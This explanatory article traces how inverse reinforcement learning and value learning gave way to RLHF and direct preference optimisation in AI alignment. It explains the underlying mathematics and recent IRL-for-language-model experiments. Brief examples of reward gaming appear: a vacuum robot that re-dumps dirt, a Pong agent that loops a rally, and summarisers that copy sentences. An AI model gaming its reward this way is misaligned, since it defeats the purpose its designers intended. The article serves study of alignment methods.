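# The decline of inverse reinforcement learning and value learning in AI alignment research

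## What inverse reinforcement learning and value learning set out to do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state, action or outcome, and so defines what the agent should bring about. Value learning is the broader programme of having an AI system learn what people value instead of giving it a fixed objective. In the 2010s both ideas were near the centre of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. They lost most of that standing after pretrained language models arrived and developers began steering those models with a simpler technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

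### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

Reinforcement learning can describe Ruth making coffee in her kitchen, while a household robot watches, with a few terms. The state is everything about the kitchen that matters at one moment, for example that the kettle is cold, the beans are in the cupboard and the mug is empty. An action is something Ruth can do next, such as filling the kettle. Each action leads to a new state, which can depend on chance, since the grinder sometimes jams. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state she might be in. The reward function scores each step, perhaps +10 for a hot coffee and −1 for every minute spent making it. Discounting makes later rewards count for less. If the discount factor γ (gamma) is 0.9, a coffee worth 10 that is two steps away counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.1.

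Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the environment and the reward and searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted total reward. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reversed this problem in a three-page paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). In the reversed problem, the robot is given Ruth's behaviour, knows how the kitchen works, and has to find the reward. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms for doing so. It assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal, and it covers both the case in which the robot knows Ruth's entire policy and the more realistic case in which it has watched her on only a limited number of mornings.

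Ng and Russell preferred learning a person's reward function to copying her behavior because they considered the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in Jordan Alexander's *Learning from humans*, The Gradient, 2018). If Ruth moves house, a record of her movements (two steps left, reach up, open the door) is useless in the new kitchen. But she still likes coffee and dislikes fuss, and the robot can work out new movements from those preferences.

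If the reward is zero everywhere, nothing Ruth does is better or worse than anything else, so every policy is optimal, including the one the robot has just watched. Zero everywhere is therefore always a correct but useless answer to the inverse problem as stated. So is a reward of 7 everywhere. One morning's evidence also can't rule out a reward for the smell of freshly ground beans, or for holding something warm. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal.

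Ng and Russell described that set exactly. Label the actions so that a₁ is whatever Ruth's policy picks in each state, let P_a be the table of probabilities with which action a leads from each state to each other state, let I be the identity matrix, and let R be the list of rewards, one per state. Her policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every entry. The right-hand part, (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R, turns immediate rewards into long-run values: how good it is to be in each state if Ruth carries on as she does. The left-hand part compares where her own action takes her with where the alternative would have taken her. So the condition amounts to saying that no single departure from her habits would land her, on average, in a better place. With R = 0 it reads 0 ≥ 0, and it holds.

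To choose one reward out of the set, they added two preferences. As The Gradient explains, the algorithm favours rewards that put the widest gap between the observed action and the next best one, and it favours small rewards that are zero in most states. Both preferences fit into a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. They break ties by selecting a simpler hypothesis about Ruth, but they aren't evidence about her. Later proofs showed that part of the ambiguity remains even with unlimited data.

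### Behaviour that is only roughly rational

Inferring reward from behaviour requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how what a person wants relates to what they do. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) treats the need for this assumption as the root of the problem. The simplest behavioural model is perfect optimality, but it describes people poorly. If Ruth loves coffee but makes tea one morning because she is half asleep, a robot that assumes she is a perfect optimiser has to conclude that she did not prefer coffee.

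The usual repair is Boltzmann rationality, in which a person chooses better options exponentially more often, but not always. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace its use in IRL to papers by Ramachandran and Amir in 2007 and by Ziebart and colleagues in 2008. In symbols:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a))

Here P(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s, and Q(s,a) is the discounted total reward she can expect if she takes a now and acts well afterwards. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so each action's probability is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions. The number β (beta) sets how closely behaviour tracks value. Suppose coffee has a Q of 2 for Ruth this morning and tea a Q of 1. With β = 0, she is equally likely to make either. With β = 1 she makes coffee about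 73% of the time, and with β = 5 more than 99%. As β grows without limit, her behaviour approaches that of the perfect optimiser.

The robot uses the formula in reverse to infer Ruth's values from her choices. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses, equally likely at first: Ruth values coffee one point above tea, or tea one point above coffee. With β = 1, she is e (about 2.7) times as likely to choose coffee under the coffee hypothesis, so one coffee raises the robot's confidence in that hypothesis from 50% to 73%. Three coffees in a row raise it to 95%. If she then chooses tea once, that cancels the evidence from one coffee, whereas a robot that assumed she always chose optimally would have to reject the coffee hypothesis. The formula cannot represent a mistake Ruth makes reliably. If she leaves the hob on every morning, a robot using the Boltzmann model will tend to infer that she prefers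 it on.

### Why alignment researchers took it up

Roboticists in 2004 saw IRL as a way to get a helicopter to fly like an expert pilot, while people worried about advanced AI saw it as a way to avoid writing the objective down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin with a warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". They illustrate how this can go wrong with an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which someone programs a robot to vacuum and rewards it each time it cleans up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again, all day long. The reward function looks like a sensible first attempt, but it leads to behavior nobody wanted.

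In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher then at Berkeley, argued for learning the objective from data. People are unlikely to write down a good specification by thinking hard, because small errors in it can have bad results. Machine learning is good at picking the right hypothesis out of a vast space, so it could be used to pick the objective. *Value Learning*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, credits the idea to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper "Learning What to Value". The entry describes a learner that weighs many possible sets of values by how likely each one is, so value learning included an explicit probability distribution over the objective from early on.

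Hadfield-Menell and co-workers proposed inverse reward design in 2017, according to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The method treats the reward function a designer writes, even a flawed one, as evidence of the one the designer meant, given the setting the designer had in mind. A robot built that way would assume that whoever wrote "reward for cleaning up dirt" was picturing an ordinary living room where nobody dumps dirt on purpose. In experiments, the method made undesirable behaviour less likely.

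The crudest version of the plan for advanced AI was to collect a very large record of human behaviour, most obviously from the internet, and use IRL to infer a reward function that represents human values. A powerful system would then be trained by reinforcement learning to maximise that function. The plan may seem odder now than it did then. The most impressive AI systems of the mid-2010s were game players such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which were extremely good at maximising a score but had no information about what people want, so someone would have to supply the score. Researchers knew the plan was naive, and much of the work described below came from trying to fix it.

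### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How much the machine would have to learn about Ruth depends on what is meant by a system that "learns what I want". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw that his colleagues meant quite different things by this, and he described the two ends of the range in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (2015).

At the narrow end, the robot learns Ruth's immediate goals, such as having coffee by seven, keeping the house quiet until eight, and keeping the good mug out of the dishwasher. It helps with these and corrects slips that she would recognise as slips. At the ambitious end, it learns her preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough that it could keep pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow. Even in the short term, it might act very differently from how Ruth would have acted, because doing so serves her deeper aims better. For example, it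 might stop making the coffee because it decides that her real interest lies in sleeping more.

Christiano found the ambitious version attractive in theory but very hard. It needs answers to questions on which people are unsure or contradict themselves, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and it has to extend those answers to technologies and populations that nobody has encountered. He doubted that there is a single "what I want" in many such cases, and he thought it unclear how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power. The narrow version looked tractable. The worry was that it might be beside the point, because a sufficiently clever machine will make much better long-term plans than any human, and people will want to use them, which takes more than correcting small errors.

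Christiano replied that narrow goals can achieve more than they seem to. Staying in effective control of one's AI systems is itself a fairly clear, near-term goal. A machine that had learned this goal robustly could use all its ingenuity to gather resources for Ruth while leaving her in charge of them, and it could keep asking her questions as circumstances changed. A machine that understood her short-term aims could also help her deliberate with fewer mistakes, and her conclusions might define her values better than anything inferred from how she spends her mornings. Christiano concluded that safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss the narrow version, but he admitted that nobody yet understood well how it related to the control of superintelligent systems.

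Many of them did have the ambitious version in mind. As late as February 2019, a notice for a Cambridge reading group, Garriga Alonso's *Ambitious Value Learning*, described it as the "traditional" AI safety research agenda. The group was reading texts by Shah, who was arguing against it. He had defined ambitious value learning as learning an explicit utility function (for present purposes, a reward function over whole histories) that captures what humans care about, so that a machine that pursues it more capably than people do can make the world better than they could. Much of the IRL literature aimed only at imitation, which at best matches the demonstrator. The difference matters because a machine must identify which of Ruth's actions are mistakes to outdo her, and it cannot do that from the actions alone.

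Shah also cautioned that even with a perfect method for inferring the function from limitless data, a real system might start acting before its estimate had settled, or meet situations in which the estimate no longer held. He thought the proposal answered only the question of how to define the behaviour we want, and said in the comments that it was probably the wrong thing to aim for. His follow-up post, *What is narrow value learning?* (2019), describes narrow value learning as a way to produce the behaviour we want in some limited domain, with no guarantee about novel circumstances.

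### The assistance game

In the setup described so far, the robot only watches Ruth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised two objections to this. The first is that a robot that infers Ruth's reward function and adopts it as its own will try to get coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by giving the robot the fixed aim of getting Ruth what she wants, which it can do better as it learns about her. The second, more serious objection is that standard IRL assumes Ruth acts as if nobody were watching, and making coffee efficiently in front of a silent robot is a bad way to teach it. Ruth could teach it more by showing it where the spare beans are and what happens if the pot stays on the hotplate, and the robot could learn more by asking what the button with the picture of steam is for.

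So they recast the problem as a game in which a person and a machine share one reward that only the person knows. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), though later writers mostly call it an assistance game. The players are a human H and a robot R, each with a set of actions. The game also specifies the possible states of the world and the probabilities for how the state changes given what both players do. The reward depends on the state, both actions, and a hidden parameter θ (theta) that encodes what the person wants. At the start, θ is drawn from a distribution known to both players, but only the human sees its value. At every step, both players see the state and act, then see each other's action and collect the same reward.

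Teaching and asking need no separate rule here because both can raise the expected reward. Suppose the robot thinks coffee and tea are equally likely to be the right drink for Ruth this morning. The right drink is worth 10 to her, the wrong one is worth nothing, and being asked a question annoys her enough to subtract 1. Guessing is worth 5 on average and asking is worth 9, so the robot asks. Once it is 95% sure she wants coffee, guessing is worth 9.5 and it stops asking. Later work used the same uncertainty to argue that a machine of this kind would let a person switch it off.

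The case for teaching is less obvious, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked it out with a small example about paperclips and staples. The version here keeps their numbers but uses coffee and tea. Ruth is expecting many guests. She makes two cups, in any mix of coffee and tea, while the robot watches. The robot then makes the rest without her, choosing between 90 coffees, 90 teas, or 50 of each. Each coffee is worth θ to her and each tea 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

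Let θ be 0.49, so that Ruth very slightly prefers tea. If she thinks only of her own two cups, she makes two teas, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that takes her for an expert acting in isolation infers that θ is below one half. It does best to act on the mean of its belief, 0.25, so it makes 90 teas. Those are worth 45.9 to Ruth, whereas 50 of each would have been worth 50. Had she made one coffee and one tea, she would have lost 0.02 on her own cups and gained 4.1 on the robot's. When both play their best, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.446 to 0.554. At the lower limit, 92 teas, counting hers and the robot's, are worth exactly as much to her as 51 of each drink, so 92(1 − θ) = 51.

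In some games, then, a sensible demonstrator would not behave as classical IRL assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this and then tested it in simulation. A program standing in for the human moved around a grid for half of the available time. The robot inferred the reward from that path and took over from a random position. Across 500 randomly drawn rewards for each condition, the robot estimated the reward more accurately and performed better after paths chosen to be instructive than after paths that simply maximised reward. The reward-maximising path went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. The instructive path also visited the second-best spot. The robot learned most when it assumed a middling β (the paper writes λ). If it assumed random behaviour, it could learn nothing from the path, and if it assumed perfect behaviour,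 too many different rewards predicted the same path.

No people took part in these experiments, and the rewards were simple weighted sums of three or ten features. The optimal solution also assumes that the human and robot agree in advance on how to interpret each other's actions, which the paper calls infeasible in reality. The paper did show that the robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ, which reduces the two-player game to a well-studied but still difficult type of single-agent problem. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a solution method that needs much less computation and doesn't require the human to be rational. In the larger problems this method could solve, the human again acted to teach the robot, and the robot did better when it interpreted those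 actions as teaching.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF also learns a reward from people, but uses simpler evidence. In the version that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* surveys, three processes run at the same time: an agent acts in its environment and trains against a learned reward function, people look at pairs of short clips of its behaviour and say which they prefer, and a network learns the reward function from those choices.

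For language models, the steps usually come one after another. A pretrained model writes two or more answers to the same request, such as how to descale a coffee machine, and raters pick the one they like better. Raters are people who compare or score outputs to produce training data. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a network that predicts which outputs raters prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model until its answers score well on the reward model. Some later methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The whole family of methods is called preference fine-tuning. Ruth, who later asks the language model about her own coffee machine, may not have been one of the raters. In the standard version, the reward model also gives each answer a single score, whereas the robot in the assistance game kept a probability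 distribution over what Ruth might want.

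## How preference fine-tuning took their place

The method that displaced IRL began as a way around IRL's need for demonstrations. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody knows how to write a good reward function, such as scrambling an egg. People can't demonstrate how to move a nonhuman body with many joints, but they can tell good movement from bad, so the researchers asked them to compare examples of behavior instead.

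The lead author, Paul Christiano, had separated narrow from ambitious value learning two years earlier. He and his co-authors wrote that the work could be seen as an instance of cooperative IRL in which the human can only state preferences, and they did not present it as a break with the older agenda.

Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, then compared pairs of clips lasting a second or two, typically taking three to five seconds per query. The method modelled their choices by applying the Boltzmann formula to each clip's total reward, and assumed that they answered at random 10% of the time. With 700 comparisons per task, agents on eight simulated robotics tasks performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons, agents learned substantially on most of the seven Atari games tested, though with human feedback the agent never got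 past the first level of Q*bert. The researchers themselves taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour.

People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari game took about five hours of rating, which cost $36 at the US minimum wage, and about $25 of computing, so human time was no longer the obvious obstacle. But people had to keep making comparisons during training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, one agent learned to play Pong without losing or scoring points, repeating the same rally indefinitely.

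### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, moved the method to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. Their reason was that people often express complicated information about values in words, which simulated robots and Atari games leave out. Raters picked the best of four pieces of text, and the researchers trained the language model to maximise

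R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score, ρ the pretrained model and π the model in training. The second term penalizes drift from the pretrained model, and β sets the strength of that penalty (this β is different from the one in Boltzmann rationality). If training makes an answer e times as likely as before, the penalty subtracts β from its score. Without the penalty, the model can learn to produce badly written text that still gets a high score.

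When the task was to write in a given style, raters preferred the new model's text to the original's 86% of the time after 5,000 comparisons. Summarising was harder. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had become what the researchers called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the article and skipped the preamble. Raters preferred these summaries to the human-written reference summaries, but not to the article's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were judging accuracy quickly by checking whether the text was copied. A year later, the models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) wrote summaries of Reddit posts that people preferred both to the reference summaries and to those of much larger models trained only to imitate.

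InstructGPT extended the method from single tasks to almost anything a customer might type. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for training. For each of another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers, which gave the reward model 6 to 36 pairs of answers to learn from.

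Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The final training of the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues argued that developers would adopt a method that needed so little extra computing and caused little loss of ability elsewhere. They also valued the feedback from systems that customers were using, since earlier alignment research had been mostly theoretical or confined to small artificial settings. They conceded that this approach doesn't directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

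ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI called it a sibling of InstructGPT and said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in data collection. The first widely used assistant built on a large language model was therefore trained with RLHF, and no comparable system had come out of IRL or assistance games.

### What pretraining had already supplied

In the classical IRL setup, the robot starts with a model of how Ruth's kitchen works but no information about Ruth herself. A language model starts fine-tuning after learning to predict an enormous amount of human writing, which includes people complaining about cold coffee, thanking each other for clear instructions and arguing about what is fair. It can already produce careful, rude or useless answers to her question about descaling. On this account, the comparisons only have to make helpful answers more likely, not teach the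 model what helpfulness is.

Several results fit the idea that language models had some of the wanted behaviour before any training on comparisons, though none of the experiments set out to prove it. When Ziegler and colleagues increased the data for their style tasks from 5,000 comparisons to 20,000, raters chose the model with more data only 52% of the time for one style and 53% for the other. Over 96% of InstructGPT's training prompts were in English, yet the model could sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although Ouyang and colleagues didn't measure how reliably and noticed that it often replied in English. GPT-3 also improved a good deal, without training on comparisons, when the researchers put a few well-chosen examples in front of the request. InstructGPT's win rate was 85% against GPT-3 without those examples and 71% against GPT-3 with them.

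Developers also no longer needed a detailed model of the person they wanted to help. IRL had left the machine to infer what a person intended, but for InstructGPT about 40 contractors made that inference. Their instructions were to work out what the writer of each prompt had probably intended and to skip the prompt if that was very unclear. They knew nothing about the writer beyond the prompt, but they had a lifetime's experience of what people tend to mean.

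Ouyang and colleagues didn't claim that their model had learned human values, which would be a much larger achievement than a usable assistant. They wrote that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their raters and themselves. Those raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the researchers acknowledged that a rater might interpret a prompt differently from what its author wanted.

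### Training without a separate reward model

By 2023 even the learned reward function had become optional. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the penalised objective above and uses the fact that its best solution has an exact form:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The ideal model takes the pretrained model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one, and computing it would require a sum over every possible answer. Solving for the reward gives

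r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, so the hard-to-compute Z term is the same for both and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. This leaves the change in each answer's probability since pretraining. Developers can therefore replace the reward model's scores with the language model's own probabilities and train directly on the comparisons.

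Suppose the pretrained model is equally likely to tell Ruth to descale her machine with vinegar or with citric acid, and raters prefer the citric acid answer 73% of the time. That corresponds to a reward difference of 1. With β = 1, training on this pair settles when the citric acid answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the vinegar one, and no network has to compute the reward difference.

In the 2023 experiments, direct preference optimisation (DPO) matched or outperformed existing forms of RLHF with almost no tuning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement and more stable in training. DPO is also further than RLHF from the original aim of IRL. Ng and Russell wanted the reward function because it could be applied in a new setting, such as a different kitchen, where a record of movements could not. DPO leaves the reward implicit in a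 policy, and the 2023 paper left open how such a policy handles unfamiliar inputs compared with one trained on an explicit reward model.

### Written principles, AI feedback and checked rewards

Human comparisons have since become one source of training signal among several. In *Lecture 8* (2026) of his course on RLHF and related training methods, Nathan Lambert observes that most of the training after pretraining that the course covers involves some notion of a correct answer, such as the solution to a maths problem or a program that passes its tests. Software checks the result and issues the reward. Developers use preferences when there is no right answer, for example to judge which of two poems about a goldfish is better.

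Even the preference pairs can be made without a rater. In one of Lambert's examples, a developer asks a model to describe the ocean entirely in lowercase, asks again without that condition, and records the lowercase answer as the preferred one. Code can check the condition at no cost. Lambert reports that in narrow domains such pairs can work better than pairs chosen for general quality.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey of the field by Arb Research, describes two further sources of training signal. The first is critiques and preferences that AI systems generate. The second is long natural-language documents in which developers state the values and rules a model should follow. Developers train the model on these documents with techniques such as Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against the written principles.

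Companies keep their training recipes private, so it is hard to say how much each source contributes. Human data is certainly still used. Lambert says that a typical contract for it is about $500,000 and that buyers throw out much of the first batches.

These newer methods move practice further from inferring values from behaviour. An automatic check is a hand-written reward function, which value learning was supposed to make unnecessary, but it is practical where a program can recognise success. Written principles also return to specifying objectives directly. Shah thought in 2018 that people were unlikely to write down a good objective by thinking hard about it, but specifications are now written for language models, which can interpret them. A reinforcement learning agent rewarded for cleaning up dirt only maximises a number, so it may tip the dirt out and clean it up again. A language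 model has been trained on enough text about housework to infer that nobody wants this, though it may not act on that understanding.

The vocabulary of preference learning and IRL also diverged. As late as 2021, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* stated that researchers generally formulate preference learning as an IRL problem. Lambert now calls IRL "conceptually close but oddly absent from RLHF practice".

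### How small the older agendas became

The *Shallow review* organises about 800 links to work in technical AI safety. It lists five papers under assistance games, compared with 22 outputs on AI control (extracting useful work from systems that may be trying to subvert their overseers) and 44 on sparse coding, a technique for decomposing a network's internal activity. IRL and value learning have no headings of their own, but some related work appears under "RL safety", which includes problems in reward learning and has 11 outputs.

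The imbalance in staff looks larger still. The review estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense" work on adjusting models by optimising their output. Most are in training teams at the big companies, and the review says that most of the industry funds them. It gives no estimate of staff or money for assistance games. Its entry on the subject, *Assistance games, assistive agents*, names five researchers, including Russell and Anca Dragan, a co-author of the original assistance-game paper. One of the five papers it lists is *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, so even under this heading some researchers have stopped inferring rewards, the step that defined IRL.

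These numbers are weak evidence. The reviewers say that they are not specialists in almost any of the areas and spent only about two hours on each entry. They selected outputs from public papers and posts, which leaves out unpublished work at companies, and someone else might have sorted several papers differently between assistance games and RL safety. A commenter also reported that the section on their organisation's work paired correct links with titles that appeared to be made up. A count for one year can't show a decline by itself. The case for a decline rests on comparing that year's share, well under 1% of the links, with early 2019, when the notice for the Cambridge reading group still called ambitious value learning the field's traditional agenda. That difference is too large to be explained by a few miscounted papers.

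IRL remains in active use outside alignment. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews research up to August 2026 that infers from recorded journeys how travellers weigh time, cost and convenience. Under certain assumptions, the Boltzmann-style version of IRL relies on the same equations as econometricians' models of sequential choice. Transport planners, unlike chatbot makers, have a reason to keep modelling people, because they want to know what drivers will do when a bridge closes or a toll goes up, and no rater can tell them that by comparing two answers. Tran and colleagues caution that a reward function which reproduces today's routes may still predict the effect of a new toll badly, and they found little evidence so far from real interventions.

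## The view that reward modelling absorbed inverse reinforcement learning

Some researchers would dispute that preference fine-tuning displaced IRL. They consider fitting a reward model to raters' choices a form of IRL that uses comparisons instead of the demonstrations earlier researchers used. The argument for this view is mostly mathematical and starts from the formula developers use to train reward models.

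### Boltzmann choice between two options

A rater who compares two answers has only two options, with rewards r₁ and r₂, so under Boltzmann rationality

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(βr₁) / (exp(βr₁) + exp(βr₂)).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(βr₁) leaves

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(β(r₁ − r₂)),

where σ (sigma) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If β = 1 and the first answer is better by 1, raters choose it 73% of the time. A gap of 2 raises this to 88%, and with no gap they choose at random. Ruth chose coffee over tea with the same probability of 73% because that was the same calculation.

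Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. In RLHF, developers adjust the reward model until the choices that raters actually made are as probable as possible. That means maximising

log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

summed over all the comparisons, where y⁺ is the answer a rater preferred for prompt x and y⁻ is the one they rejected. β has disappeared because the reward model can absorb it: doubling β and halving every reward leaves the predictions unchanged. Adding the same number to both rewards changes nothing either, which is one of several things that comparisons cannot identify.

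### Demonstrations, corrections and the off switch as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended this reasoning from comparisons to much of what a person might do around a robot. They treat each piece of behaviour as a choice that is roughly rational given the reward the person has in mind. To interpret it, a designer has to specify the set of options the person was choosing from, which may be implicit. The designer also needs a grounding function ψ (psi), which converts each option into something the robot could do, because the reward function scores the robot's behaviour and can't score a shove or a sentence directly. The probability that the person chooses option c is then

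P(c | r) ∝ exp(β · r(ψ(c))).

| What Ruth does | What she was choosing from | What the robot compares |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two clips | The two clips | The clips themselves |
| Makes coffee while the robot watches | Every way she could have acted | Those ways of acting |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push she could have given | Its planned movement, bent to fit each push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Standing still from now on, or carrying on |
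| Gives an instruction | Other instructions she could have given | The movements that fit each instruction |

Suppose the robot is carrying Ruth's good mug to the dishwasher. Letting it continue is worth −2 to her and having it stand still is worth 0, so with β = 1 she switches it off 88% of the time. Mathematically, her choice is another comparison between two courses of action. The robot can learn from it that it should stop now and that the mug doesn't belong in the dishwasher.

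Instructions work similarly. "Keep off the rug" is consistent with standing in the corner all day, but if Ruth had wanted that, she would probably have asked for it.

As β grows without limit, the formula becomes a set of inequalities requiring the chosen option to be at least as good as every alternative. Ng and Russell's condition was of this kind. A robot can also estimate a single reward from different kinds of evidence, such as demonstrations, shoves and presses of the off switch. It does this by multiplying their probabilities, provided that the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward.

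Jeon and colleagues also tested which kind of feedback would be most informative for a robot to request. In their test environments, demonstrations were best early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine adjustments. InstructGPT's contractors happened to work in that order, first writing example answers and then ranking the model's. But its developers used the written answers only for the model to imitate, so that stage counts as reward inference only if imitation does.

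### Imitation as a special case of IRL

Imitation looks like the opposite of IRL, since Ng and Russell wanted the reward function precisely to avoid copying. Developers nevertheless begin fine-tuning by copying. They adjust the model to make the demonstrated answers as probable as possible, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, and roboticists call it behaviour cloning. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived an IRL method that contains it as a special case. Their method minimises the average, over the demonstrations, of

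λ(v(s) + log π(a|s) − γv(s′))² − log π(a|s).

Here s is the text so far, a is the next token, s′ is the text with that token added, π is the model, γ is the discount factor and v is a learned estimate of how valuable a piece of text is. The expression in brackets is, up to a scaling factor, the reward that the model's probabilities imply. The square penalises large rewards, much as Ng and Russell's algorithm favoured small ones. Setting λ (lambda) to zero removes the penalty and leaves only the last term, which is ordinary maximum likelihood, or plain imitation.

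Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, arrived at a similar link by comparing whole answers. A developer who wants the model's answers to resemble a demonstrator's can concentrate on penalising the model for missing answers that the demonstrator would give. This turns out to be the same objective as ordinary fine-tuning. The developer can instead penalise it for giving answers that the demonstrator would not give. That requires the probability that the demonstrator would have written any given answer, which nobody knows. The usual way round this is to train a classifier to tell the demonstrator's answers from the model's. If D is the probability the classifier assigns to the demonstrator, the reward is

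r = log D − log(1 − D).

If the demonstrator is three times as likely as the model to write a given answer, a perfect classifier returns D = 0.75 and the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. The model then trains on this reward as it would on one learned from raters.

The equivalence with imitation is weaker than it first looks. Ordinary fine-tuning is algebraically a special case of IRL, but at λ = 0 the value estimate v drops out of the formula, so the method no longer infers anything about reward. Wulfmeier and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the implied rewards of generated summaries and a standard score for overlap with a reference summary. It was 0.64 for a version of their IRL method and −0.05 for plain imitation. For translation it was 0.43 against −0.05, and for maths problems 0.17 against −0.02. The reward one can read out of ordinary fine-tuning is therefore close to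 useless.

### What IRL added to fine-tuning

If IRL and fine-tuning are closely related, restoring the missing reward should improve language models, and in several experiments it did. On English-to-German translation, plain imitation scored 32.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Wulfmeier and colleagues' method scored between 33.7 and 35.7, depending on λ, and 34.6 at the setting that did best on the development data. Gains on summaries and maths problems were small, though the model's answers became more varied. Each training update took 4% longer for the smallest T5 model and 31% longer for the largest. All the models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and the scores came from automatic measures.

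In the *Inverse-RLignment* experiments, GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and much smaller models learned from them. Sun and van der Schaar recognised that a classifier trained to distinguish GPT-4's answers from a small model's might learn to detect phrases typical of GPT-4 instead of what made its answers good. They therefore trained the classifier to distinguish the small model's answers before and after fine-tuning, and used it as a reward to pick the best of many answers. GPT-4, as judge, preferred these picks to the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers 93% of the time on helpfulness and 68% of the time on harmlessness.

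Much of that gain probably came from having many answers to pick from, since a reward model trained on preferences won 94% of comparisons on helpfulness in the same test. In a more informative direct comparison of the two rewards, the one learned from demonstrations won 42% to 23% on harmlessness and lost 32% to 38% on helpfulness, with the rest tied. A reward learned without any preference data was about as useful as one learned from it, as one would expect if both kinds of data are evidence of the same thing.

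*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) came closer to classical IRL, because its reward depends on eight named properties of an answer, including length and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, and a separate classifier for each audience learned how much each property mattered. Another language model compared the trained models' answers with those of the original 3-billion-parameter model. Excluding ties, the model with ordinary fine-tuning won 79.0% of these comparisons. Further training on the inferred reward raised this to 85.8%, and DPO raised it to 82.0%, though the margins of error overlap.

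Training the fine-tuned model to maximise the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores lowered its win rate to 73.8%. The classifiers had therefore learned something useful from the demonstrations about how to weigh the properties. But without ordinary fine-tuning first, training on the inferred reward achieved a win rate of only 72.1%, so in this experiment IRL worked better as a supplement to imitation than as a replacement for it. With only 500 demonstrations, IRL raised the fine-tuned model's win rate from 57.9% to 65.5%.

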